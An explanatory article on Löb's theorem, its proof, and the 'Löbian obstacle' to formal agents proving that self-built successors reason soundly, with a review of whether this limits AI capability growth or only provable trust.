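# Does the Löbian obstacle limit how capable a self-improving system can become, or only what it can prove about its successors?

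## What does Löb's theorem say about a system judging its own reasoning?

Löb's theorem, published by the German mathematician Martin Löb in 1955, concerns what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It implies that a consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The theorem has drawn attention outside logic because of machines that might rewrite their own code or build other machines. If such a machine reasons by formal proof, and must have a guarantee that its successor (the machine it builds, or its own later version) will reason correctly, the theorem seems to rule out that guarantee whenever the successor uses the same axioms. Writers disagree about whether this limits how far a machine can improve itself or only what it can prove about the result.

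### Theories, proofs and truth

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, specified precisely enough that a machine can check proofs. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula is a theorem. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover adding one, addition and multiplication, and include a principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

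A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. This is a minimal demand, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, true or false. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, which for PA means true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness is the stronger property. A sound theory must be consistent, because a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can have false theorems.

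In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to express such statements about PA in PA's own language. He assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, much as a computer stores a text file as one long binary number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with numbers. Since PA is a theory of numbers, its language has a formula that holds of two numbers x and y exactly when x codes a proof of the formula that y codes. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of it gives the provability predicate. Applied to the code of a formula φ, this predicate is usually written □φ and read "φ is provable in PA".

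φ and □φ are different statements, and the rest depends on keeping them apart. φ might be about prime numbers. □φ is about whether a number of a certain kind exists, namely one that codes a proof of φ.

With this notation PA can come close to expressing its own soundness. The natural attempt is the collection of all statements of the form

□φ → φ

The soundness schema for Peano arithmetic (PA) is the collection of statements of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. Logicians also call these statements reflection principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the schema uses infinitely many statements because the single statement "everything PA proves is true" needs a predicate for truth, and Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth.

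### The theorem and its proof

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers one case of the schema. If ⊥ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", or "PA is consistent". Gödel's theorem is that PA does not prove this sentence if PA is consistent.

Löb's theorem settles all the others. It grew out of a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's answer, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, is that PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. (Löb credited this general form to his paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.) That case is trivial because a proof of φ becomes, with one more step, a proof of "if anything at all, then φ".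 Henkin's sentence is therefore provable, since PA proves that its provability implies it.

The proof is short enough to give in full. It needs three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A proof of φ is a concrete object, and PA can verify by calculation that it is a proof.
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Proofs of "if φ then ψ" and of φ combine into a proof of ψ.
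- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 again, carried out inside PA.

It also needs the diagonal lemma, which makes self-reference possible. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to C applied to the sentence's own code number. When C(x) is "if x is provable, then φ", the lemma gives a sentence L, called the Löb sentence, that PA proves equivalent to □L → φ.

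Suppose PA proves □φ → φ for some particular φ. The derivation below is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on provability logic, with the small steps filled in. Every line is a theorem of PA.

1. □φ → φ. This is the supposition.
2. L ↔ (□L → φ). From the diagonal lemma.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)). From one direction of line 2, by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ). From line 3, by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). From line 4, by D2 again.
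6. □L → □□L. This is D3.
7. □L → □φ. From lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → φ. From lines 7 and 1.
9. L. From line 8 and the other direction of line 2.
10. □L. From line 9, by D1.
11. φ. From lines 8 and 10.

So PA proves φ, as the theorem claims. The proof uses the supposition only in line 8. Lines 2 to 7 hold for any φ, including false ones, and cause no problem, because line 7 only links the provability of one sentence to the provability of another. The problem comes from the step from □φ to φ, which the supposition allows.

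Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. If PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, which states its own consistency, then PA proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem can look like a trick, and the philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), compares it to Curry's paradox. That paradox uses a sentence C equivalent to "if C is true, then A" to prove any sentence A. The two arguments have the same structure, but Curry's uses truth where Löb's uses provability. The step from "A is true" to A seems to be available for every A, which lets Curry's argument prove everything. PA can prove the corresponding step from "A is provable" to A only when it can already prove A, so the same problem doesn't arise. PA arguably stays consistent because it lacks most of the soundness schema.

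### One proof and every proof

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. Suppose the hypothesis is false and nobody knows it. A cautious mathematician declines to guess whether it is true, but feels safe asserting that if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, and so would have a false theorem.

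Critch wrote when the Riemann hypothesis was still open. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, so the supposition is now counterfactual, though any false sentence of arithmetic would serve as well. The proof is a library of 17 million lines written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later. The case now illustrates the other half of Löb's theorem. Lean's logic is a formal theory, far stronger than PA, and it proves the Riemann hypothesis, so it also proves "if this logic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the Riemann hypothesis". Löb's theorem allows that instance of the schema, but the instance is useless because anyone who can prove it this way already has a proof of the hypothesis.

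In November, the volunteers checked one proof. Dozens of people compiled the same library, and several independent programs checked the exported result step by step. Löb's theorem does not prevent this kind of checking. For any given sentence φ and number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, PA proves φ by that proof, and the conditional follows. If n does not, PA proves this by calculation, and the conditional holds because its condition is false. PA can therefore prove the conditional for 7, 8, or any other specific number, but unless it already proves φ, it cannot prove the general statement "if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ".

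A theory can prove that every instance of a statement about all numbers is provable and still be unable to prove the statement itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows this with the statements "0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", and so on through the numbers. PA can prove that each of these is provable by reasoning about two cases. If a given number isn't such a code, a calculation will confirm this. If it is, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement that the number isn't such a code. But PA cannot conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

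Part of the explanation is that PA's axioms also hold in structures that add extra "infinite" numbers, larger than all the ordinary natural numbers. In some of these structures, one of the extra numbers fits the formula for "code of a proof of 0 = 1". It does not encode an actual proof, because proofs are finite. But PA can prove only what holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so it cannot prove that no number fits the formula.

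Weaver illustrates the practical side of this gap with a machine that reasons within some theory and has proved that a sentence A is provable there (□A). The machine still isn't allowed to infer A until it has produced a proof of A and checked it line by line, and that proof could be astronomically long even if the proof that it exists is short. Its designers could let it do anything with a proof of □A that it could do with a proof of A, but Weaver shows that this doesn't cover every case. The machine might prove "A or □A", which should be just as good, without being able to prove either half.

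Lean's developers encountered the difference between justifying one proof and justifying every proof while trying to fix bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes two kinds of proof checker he tried to build over the summer. The first, which he calls "verifying", was meant to justify each of its steps within a simpler logical system. This would certify each proof it accepted but show little about the checker as a whole, and he abandoned it because it was too slow. The second, con-leche, is "verified", which means it comes with a proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement. This is a claim about every proof, which Löb's theorem makes hard to establish without further assumptions. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that the official Lean checker has confirmed con-leche's proof, which assumes the consistency of the set theory in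 which it models Lean's logic.

Better engineering would not remove the assumption. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's logic permits, then proving it trustworthy in Lean without any assumption would mean proving the consistency of Lean's logic within that logic, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The assumption is also a strong one. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from the known result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC, the standard set theory, remains consistent when infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" are added. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. ZFC alone is already more than ordinary mathematics requires. A mathematician who accepts Lean's axioms can follow Alpöge's proof to its conclusion without assuming anything further, but needs an extra assumption to be sure in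 advance of every proof that Lean's logic allows.

### What the theorem leaves open

Nothing here suggests that PA is unsound. If PA is sound, as practically everyone believes, then every member of the soundness schema is true, as Priest stresses in Inference. PA fails to prove most of them, but it doesn't refute them either, since a sound theory refutes no truths. There is also a good argument for PA's soundness, though it can't be carried out in PA. The axioms are true of the natural numbers and the rules lead from truths only to truths, so the theorems are true.

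A stronger theory can prove that PA is sound. ZFC can define the natural numbers as a set and prove that every theorem of PA is true of them. Proving only that PA is consistent takes much less. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction that extends past the finite numbers, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. Gödel's theorem then implies that PA cannot prove this induction principle. But a stronger theory has the same trouble with its own soundness schema. For example, adding PA's entire schema to PA as new axioms produces a new theory with a new provability predicate. If that theory is consistent, it cannot prove most instances of the schema for its own predicate.

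An inconsistent theory proves everything, including every instance of its own soundness schema, so an outsider who doubted a theory would learn nothing from its proof that it was sound. Löb's theorem rules out such proofs in consistent theories, which matters more to a reasoner who already accepts the theory, because that reasoner loses the inference from "this has a proof" to "this is so".

A few systems escape the theorem because they don't meet its conditions. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak for Gödel's coding. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a provability predicate that counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, this predicate picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one, and PA can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel's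 theorems treats this as a sign that the way one expresses provability matters. The result seems hardly reassuring, since the definition excludes in advance any proof that comes after a proof of the negation. Priest describes a more radical option, arithmetics that tolerate contradictions and prove every member of the schema but give up modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". None of these looks like a good basis for a machine that has to reason about software, including its own.

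A machine that reasons by a consistent theory of ordinary strength can check any proof it is given, but it cannot prove in general that whatever its theory proves is true. There are two ways to interpret this limit when the machine tries to improve itself.

Löb's theorem can be read as a limit on capability growth, meaning any rise in what the system can do, whether from speed, knowledge, better search or stronger axioms. On this reading, a machine that cannot certify its own standard of reasoning cannot certify a successor that shares or exceeds that standard, so improvement must stall or proceed through ever weaker successors. The theorem can also be read as limiting only provable trust, meaning a proof, in the machine's own theory, that the successor's actions will serve the machine's goal. LessWrong's *tiling agents*, a short reference entry on agents that build agents like themselves,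 defines the difficulty in this narrower way, as an inability to form trust based on formal proof. The first reading assumes that a system can become more capable only through changes it has first proved to be safe, which is not part of the mathematics.

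## How does the theorem get in the way of an agent that builds a successor?

An agent that must justify every action with a proof runs into difficulty when the action is building another agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They worked on it with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how advanced AI could keep its goals while it changed. They wanted a formal model of an agent that approves a successor much like itself, which approves another in turn, with all of them sharing the same goal.

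They prefer proof to testing because small risks add up over many rewrites. In the paper's announcement, Yudkowsky argued that a rewrite shouldn't carry its own independent chance of catastrophic failure. If that chance is 1 percent per rewrite, an agent has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred rewrites without such a failure. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step, and code on a chip behaves predictably enough to make proofs about it worthwhile.

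### From "provable" to "true"

Suppose an agent, the parent, has the goal G of keeping a reservoir from overflowing. It reasons in a formal theory T, which could be PA or something stronger, and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action will either bring about G or change nothing of importance. The parent considers building a faster successor to run the floodgates. The successor would have the same goal, theory and rule for acting.

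For any action b, let W(b) stand for "if the successor does b, then G comes about or nothing of importance changes". The parent would like to reason as follows, where each of the first three lines covers every action b open to the successor:

1. If the successor does b, then T proves W(b).
2. If T proves W(b), then W(b).
3. If the successor does b, then W(b).
4. Whatever the successor does, G comes about or nothing of importance changes.

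The parent gets line 1 by reading the successor's code, which keeps the motors off until a checker has accepted a proof of W(b). Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Line 4 follows from line 3 and the fact that an idle successor changes nothing. The parent's rule requires line 4 before the parent may build the successor.

That leaves line 2, □W(b) → W(b), which is the soundness schema for T restricted to sentences about the successor's actions. The parent has to prove it in T itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove line 2 for a given action only if it can already prove W(b) for that action. It would have to go through everything the successor might do and show, without using the successor's proofs, that each action works or that the successor won't take it, and a parent that could do this would have little need for a cleverer successor.

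The parent can check that the successor never acts without a proof of safety and never builds anything that lacks the same restriction. But these facts are about what the successor will have proved before it acts, so they belong to line 1, and the parent still cannot get from line 1 to a conclusion about the reservoir.

Human designers who trust T would accept line 2, and they would be right to if T is sound. They would then approve the successor by the argument above. The parent can't complete that argument, even though it has the same axioms and code.

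### When the parent can see the proof

The obstacle doesn't arise if the parent knows which proof the successor will find. Suppose the parent can work out that the successor will open gate 3, and that the proof it will base this on has code number n. Löb's theorem doesn't stop the parent from accepting the conclusion of a particular proof, so the parent can check that n codes a proof of W(open gate 3) and conclude that opening gate 3 works. It doesn't need line 2, because it has the proof itself.

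Weaver describes a halfway case in which a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal system. When the assistant reports a proof of the sentence that would allow the machine to act, the machine still has to fetch the proof and check it, although it already knows the check will succeed.

For an assistant, this is a bearable nuisance. Finding a proof usually takes far more work than checking it, so the machine still gains something from the help. But if the successor will run floodgates for years, the parent can't check its proofs in advance. The parent must decide today whether to build it, and those proofs will depend on floods that haven't happened yet.

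### The three demands behind the obstacle

The parent agent's problem depends on three principles that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a self-modifying agent to satisfy. A model that dropped any of them could avoid the problem but would have drawbacks.

The Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that a parent need not foresee exactly what its successor will do. MIRI's 2015 announcement of a later paper, *New report*, gives the reason: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. In the formal model, the parent may therefore reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, as in "for every action b". It may examine the code that connects proofs to motors, but it may not run a simulation to see which gate opens. This restriction rules out the easy solution of relying on particular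 proofs.

Under the tiling principle, an agent should be able to approve successors built like itself, so that the design can repeat like tiles on a floor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask more broadly under what conditions agents keep their properties over time. They also say that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for early work on agents that act by proof. The parent and successor use the same theory T because of the tiling principle. If the successor used a weaker theory, the parent might be able to prove that theory sound, but the successor would then be a different kind of agent.

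The naturalistic principle is that an agent should treat itself as part of the world, so building a successor is one more action, like opening a gate, and needs the same kind of justification. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) contrasts this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI takes for granted that its future versions will choose the best actions. It can do so because Hutter's model places the agent outside its environment, where nothing can interfere with its workings. A real machine is a physical object that other things can damage or alter.

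In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the principle applies even to an agent that leaves its code alone. The agent will still be running that code a moment later, so deciding not to change it is also a decision about a successor. The agent has to justify trusting its own next step in the same way it would justify trusting a new machine.

People disputed from the start whether a model like this can teach anything about real machines. Yudkowsky himself described the paper as very far from how a realistic AI would work, partly because first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some", in which theories like PA are written) fits the world outside a computer chip poorly. He defended the exercise by comparing it with chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building Deep Blue, the IBM machine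 that beat the world champion in 1997.

A critic in the discussion under the announcement argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as a chess program that adjusts its own weightings, or as the Chinese economy, and thought it very unlikely that work on any one such model would matter. Someone replied that a precise model, even a wrong one, lets people state precisely what it can't do. Another participant added that the worry concerned an AI that rewrites itself and has to keep its goals, and that nobody had said you must solve the Löb problem to build a general AI.

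The critic seems right that the derivation doesn't apply to machines that choose their successors in some other way. But it applies to every machine that meets its conditions, however fast or well informed, because none of its four lines depends on speed or knowledge.

### The same gap with payoffs in place of a goal

Fallenstein and Soares derive the obstacle for an agent that compares expected utilities, meaning average payoffs weighted by probability. The obstacle therefore doesn't depend on the simpler kind of goal that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give their agent, which is either achieved or not.

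Their agent has a fallback policy that gives a default action for each observation, which could be as cautious as "do nothing". The suggester, a clever component that the agent doesn't fully trust, may propose a different action, but it must attach a proof in T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default if it isn't.

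Anyone who trusts T can see why this design is safe. The agent takes either the default action or one that T proves is at least as good, so it never does worse than the default. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use the same argument when it considers building a successor of the same design.

Write EU(o, a) for the successor's expected utility when it observes o and does a, and f(o) for its default action. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that for every observation o, one of two things holds:

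- the successor does f(o), or
- it does some other action a, and T proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

In the first case there is nothing to show. In the second, the agent must infer the inequality from the fact that T proves it, for all observations and actions at once. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T already proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)) for every o and every a, including actions that no suggester would propose. As Fallenstein and Soares remark, that would make the fallback the worst possible policy. Choosing actions at random would then do at least as well as the fallback, so the verifier would be unnecessary.

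Adding the missing step as an axiom doesn't help. The diagonal lemma provides the self-reference needed to define a theory that extends ZFC and contains its own soundness schema. But by Gödel's second theorem that theory is inconsistent, so an agent using it could find a "proof" in favor of any action. An agent using plain ZFC avoids this problem, but it can't use this argument to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite.

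### Agents that quit for no good reason

A much smaller example shows the obstacle costing an agent something it could have had. Picture an endless line of agents, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each reasons in PA and chooses between three actions:

| Action of agent Aₙ | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Quit | 0 |
| Explode | −10 |
| Continue | 1/2ⁿ, plus whatever the next agent's choice pays |

If every agent continues, A₀ gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and in general Aₙ gets 2/2ⁿ, so continuing is better than quitting for all of them. But an agent that continues just before one that explodes gets at most 1 − 10 = −9, so it should have quit.

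The agents choose by searching for proofs. Each has a list of actions paired with payoffs, highest payoff first. It works down the list and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least the payoff paired with it.

Suppose the next agent's list begins with Explode and a payoff of 1. Exploding pays −10, so "Explode pays at least 1" is false. If PA is consistent, it has no proof of this sentence, and the next agent will pass over the entry. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including this one, and the next agent would explode. To rule this out, the agent before it would have to prove that PA is consistent. Since it can't do that, it can't prove that continuing will pay more than −9. It can prove that quitting pays 0, so it quits as long as 0, or some other payoff between −9 and 0, appears on its list. If all the lists are like this, every agent quits, and A₀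 gets 0 when it could have had 2.

No agent in this line would have exploded. They all quit because of what one of them would do if arithmetic were inconsistent, a possibility that almost nobody takes seriously but that PA can't rule out.

The agents avoid this problem if they search in a different order. Suppose that every list begins with Continue, paired with a payoff slightly below 2/2ⁿ, and that PA can prove this about the lists. Let C be the sentence "every agent continues". If PA proves C, then PA also proves that continuing gives each agent at least the listed payoff. Every agent's first search then succeeds, so every agent continues and C is true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □C → C. It then proves C by Löb's theorem, which usually prevents agents from trusting their successors but here allows them to.

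The rescue is fragile, though. It still works if an entry for Quit comes before the entry for Continue, provided the payoff listed with Quit is small enough, because an inconsistent PA could then cause nothing worse than a harmless Quit. But it fails if even one entry for Explode comes before Continue. Whether an agent can trust its successor therefore depends on the order in which the successor searches for proofs, even when changing that order would not change what the successor does.

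### Trusting only weaker theories

The parent's argument fails because the parent and successor use the same theory. It succeeds if the successor uses a theory that the parent can prove sound. The simplest way to arrange this is to start the first agent with extra axioms and have each successor give some up.

Let PA+1 be PA plus, for each formula φ(n), the axiom "for every number n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)". These axioms are a slightly stronger form of PA's soundness schema, covering all values of n at once. PA+2 adds the same kind of axioms about proofs in PA+1, and PA+3 adds them about proofs in PA+2.

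An agent that reasons in PA+3 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA+2. Line 2 of the parent's argument becomes "if PA+2 proves W(b), then W(b)", which follows from the axioms of PA+3. The parent doesn't have to examine later generations separately, because building a machine is one of the successor's possible actions, and the successor won't do it without a proof that it works. By the same reasoning, the PA+2 agent can approve a PA+1 agent, which can approve one that uses PA.

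The chain stops there. The PA agent can still open and close gates whenever it proves in PA that this will work, but it can't approve another agent that acts on proofs in PA. It could approve successors that use fragments of PA with less induction, since PA can prove each of these sound, but the successors' theories would keep getting weaker.

An agent also cannot regain logical strength by building a successor with stronger axioms, because such a successor is at least as hard to approve as an identical one. Suppose PA could prove that whatever PA+1 proves is true. Everything provable in PA is also provable in PA+1, so PA could then prove its own soundness schema, which Löb's theorem rules out.

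An agent that starts with a stronger theory can rewrite itself more times, but still only a finite number. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which T₀ is ZFC set theory and each later theory adds the soundness schema for the one before. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times. They call this "solution" unsatisfactory. In their model, even a decision to leave the code alone uses up a level, because it requires trust in a future version. An agent that started with a million levels and made a thousand decisions a second would run out in about 17 minutes.

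An agent could start with infinitely many levels by using PA+ω, the theory that contains all the axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on. It could then approve a successor at any of these levels, but it must choose one. If the successor uses PA+1,000,000, a million steps remain.

Ordinals extend the counting numbers into the infinite, starting with ω, then ω+1, ω+2, and eventually ω+ω and far beyond. Theories can keep adding soundness axioms past ω, along much of this sequence. An agent that starts at ω+ω can step down to ω+5, then through ω+4 and the rest to ω, and then to a finite number that it doesn't have to name until it gets there. So it can put off deciding how long the chain will be. It can't make the chain endless, because the ordinals are well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty collection of them has a smallest member, and an infinite descending sequence would have none.

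### What an agent loses on the way down

At each step down, the successor also loses some theorems that its parent could prove. One of them is always the consistency of the successor's own theory. The lost theorems can also include statements with no obvious connection to proofs, such as one about Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944.

To form the sequence that starts at 4, we write 4 in powers of 2, as 2². We replace every 2 with a 3, which gives 3³ = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. We then write 26 in powers of 3, as 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, replace each 3 that is a base with a 4, and subtract 1 to get 41. The next step goes from base 4 to base 5, and so on. (If an exponent is at least as large as the base, we write it in powers of the base too, and replace the base there as well.) The sequence continues 60, 83, 109, and keeps growing for a very long time. It eventually reaches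 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits, and Goodstein proved that the same happens from every starting number.

The proof assigns an ordinal to each term by replacing the base with ω, so that 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base either way, but subtracting 1 always lowers it. The ordinals therefore decrease even while the numbers grow. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, so the sequence of numbers must reach 0, and the chain of successors ends for the same reason.

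For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence ends. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA can't prove this for all starting numbers at once. The proof that every sequence ends needs ordinals up to ε₀, which is also where Gentzen's proof of PA's consistency goes beyond what PA can prove.

A sharper result links the soundness schema to a broader family of Goodstein sequences, in which the base may rise by more than 1 at a time. The increases may follow any primitive recursive rule, roughly one that a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes in advance. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) relates the claim that all these sequences end to Gentzen's work, and *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) gives the full equivalence. Over PA, the claim is equivalent to the statement that PA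 is "1-consistent", meaning that whenever PA proves that some calculation will finish, the calculation does finish.

1-consistency is a small part of PA's soundness schema. PA+1 includes the whole schema in its axioms, so it proves that PA is 1-consistent, and from this that all the sequences end. There is also a more direct proof for the ordinary sequences. PA proves that, for every starting number m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends. The axioms of PA+1 let an agent drop the second "PA proves" and conclude that the sequence from every m ends.

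The agent loses this theorem only at the last step, from PA+1 to PA, but earlier steps lose statements of the same type about larger ordinals. The last step shows how such a loss could affect what an agent does. Suppose someone offers the agent a program that takes any number, runs the Goodstein sequence from there, and returns control when the sequence reaches 0. The agent may install the program only if it can prove that control will always return. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can prove this and install the program. Its successor, reasoning in PA, would have to reject the program or install a version that waits for a separate proof each time someone enters a new number.

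## Does the theorem itself put a ceiling on capability?

The agents in that chain can prove less and less, and the last of them has to refuse a harmless program. One might conclude that Löb's theorem limits how capable any self-improving machine can become. With enough added assumptions, the conclusion does follow:

1. A system changes itself only in ways it can prove sound. It adopts a successor only after proving, in its own theory T, that whatever the successor proves is true.
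2. T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic.
3. A more capable successor reasons by T or by a stronger theory.
4. A theory like T cannot prove the soundness schema for itself or for any stronger theory.
5. Therefore the system never adopts a more capable successor.

The argument is valid, and line 4 is Löb's theorem. Line 2 is doubtful for most real machines, since a program that sometimes contradicts itself isn't reasoning by a consistent theory. But a defender can limit the argument to machines that reason carefully. Line 3 is false as it stands. An agent that reasons in PA+3 can approve a successor that reasons in PA+2, and if that successor runs on a far better computer, it will be more capable in most ways that matter. The defender can answer that this can happen only a finite number of times, because the levels run out.

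That leaves line 1, which carries the argument. Without it, the other lines show only that a system which adopts a successor with the same or stronger axioms does so without a proof of soundness. They imply nothing about how capable the successor is. Line 1 isn't a law of logic or an observation about machines. It is a rule that a designer might give a machine, and Fallenstein and Soares treat it that way. They warn that a designer who specifies the agent's reasoning about successors badly may get an agent that can't make even obviously good changes to itself. (A machine can also demand proof of something narrower than line 1 requires, such as a proof that one piece of code does the same job as another in less time.)

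### Who draws the strong conclusion?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closest to arguing that Löb's theorem limits capability. His 2015 paper *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a process in which a system gets better at getting better. He offers several arguments against its possibility and lists Löb's theorem among the "obstacles to RSI". He gives the theorem two sentences, saying that a sufficiently expressive formal system can't know that everything it proves is true, and that such knowledge is "necessary to verify that modified versions of the program are still consistent" with the original goal of getting smarter.

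Taken literally, that second sentence is about verification. It describes an obstacle to improvement only if a system has to verify a change before making it. That assumption is line 1 again, and Yampolskiy doesn't argue for it. His own classification includes a kind of self-improvement that does without it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a longer version of the paper, describes two ways of discovering improvements. One is to search possible programs for one the system can prove is better, and Löb's theorem bears on this method. The other, which needs no proof of soundness, is for a system with some scientific competence to engineer its replacement and test it.

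Yampolskiy has a separate argument that, if it worked, would rule out every kind of deliberate self-improvement. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself into one that solves it, the rewriting could count as part of its own method of solving the problem. So the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument uses "can't solve" in two senses. At first it means that the program in its current form can't solve the problem. By the end it means that the program couldn't solve it by any route, including by first becoming a different program. By the same reasoning, nobody who can't read Russian could ever learn to. Yampolskiy's informal version is that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one. This resembles the Vingean principle, that predicting a smarter agent's every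 move takes an equally smart agent. But building is easier than predicting. Deep Blue's programmers built a machine that beat the world chess champion, though they could not have beaten him themselves.

Yampolskiy's conclusions are milder than his list of obstacles. In the longer paper, he grants that computation has physical limits but thinks we are probably very far from them, with "plenty of room for improvement at the top". He expects the debate to continue until somebody either finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a working example, so he evidently doesn't think Löb's theorem has settled it.

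*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that diminishing returns and "fundamental logical limitations on internal reasoning" both constrain long-run capability growth. Of the two, only diminishing returns limit the size of later gains.

Majumdar measures capability as the share of a fixed collection of tasks that a system can solve, with more weight on tasks that come up more often. He assumes that each system in a sequence can still do everything its predecessors could. The share then never falls, and it can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains must eventually shrink toward zero. For example, a system that solves half the tasks can be followed by at most 50 steps that each add a full percentage point. This result doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, and Majumdar notes that the proof doesn't use the section on logic. The result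 also allows a sequence to go from 1 percent to 99 percent in a single step.

Majumdar shows in the logical section that every system in the sequence leaves some sentence of arithmetic undecided. That sentence can differ from system to system, since a later system with more axioms may decide one that an earlier system couldn't. Majumdar also doesn't show that such sentences carry any weight among the tasks. They could make up a tiny share of what anyone wants a machine to do.

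Other recent papers claim a limit on certification but not on growth in capability. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) calls schemes for recursive self-improvement "ill-posed" if they rely on a system certifying its own general intelligence. It also says that its framework doesn't argue against progress in AI, and that an agent may still improve on the tasks it can observe. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) holds that the Löbian obstacle forbids "full certification" of a successor, but that results of this type bound recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". Its own theoretical construction requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. Grigoryan's lecture notes, *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* (2026), describe rigorous self-improvement with self-verification as "not impossible but deeply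 constrained".

Two more papers reach similar conclusions from results about what programs can decide. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next rewrite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every true improvement and nothing else. But a gate that makes mistakes can still let through a great deal of improvement.

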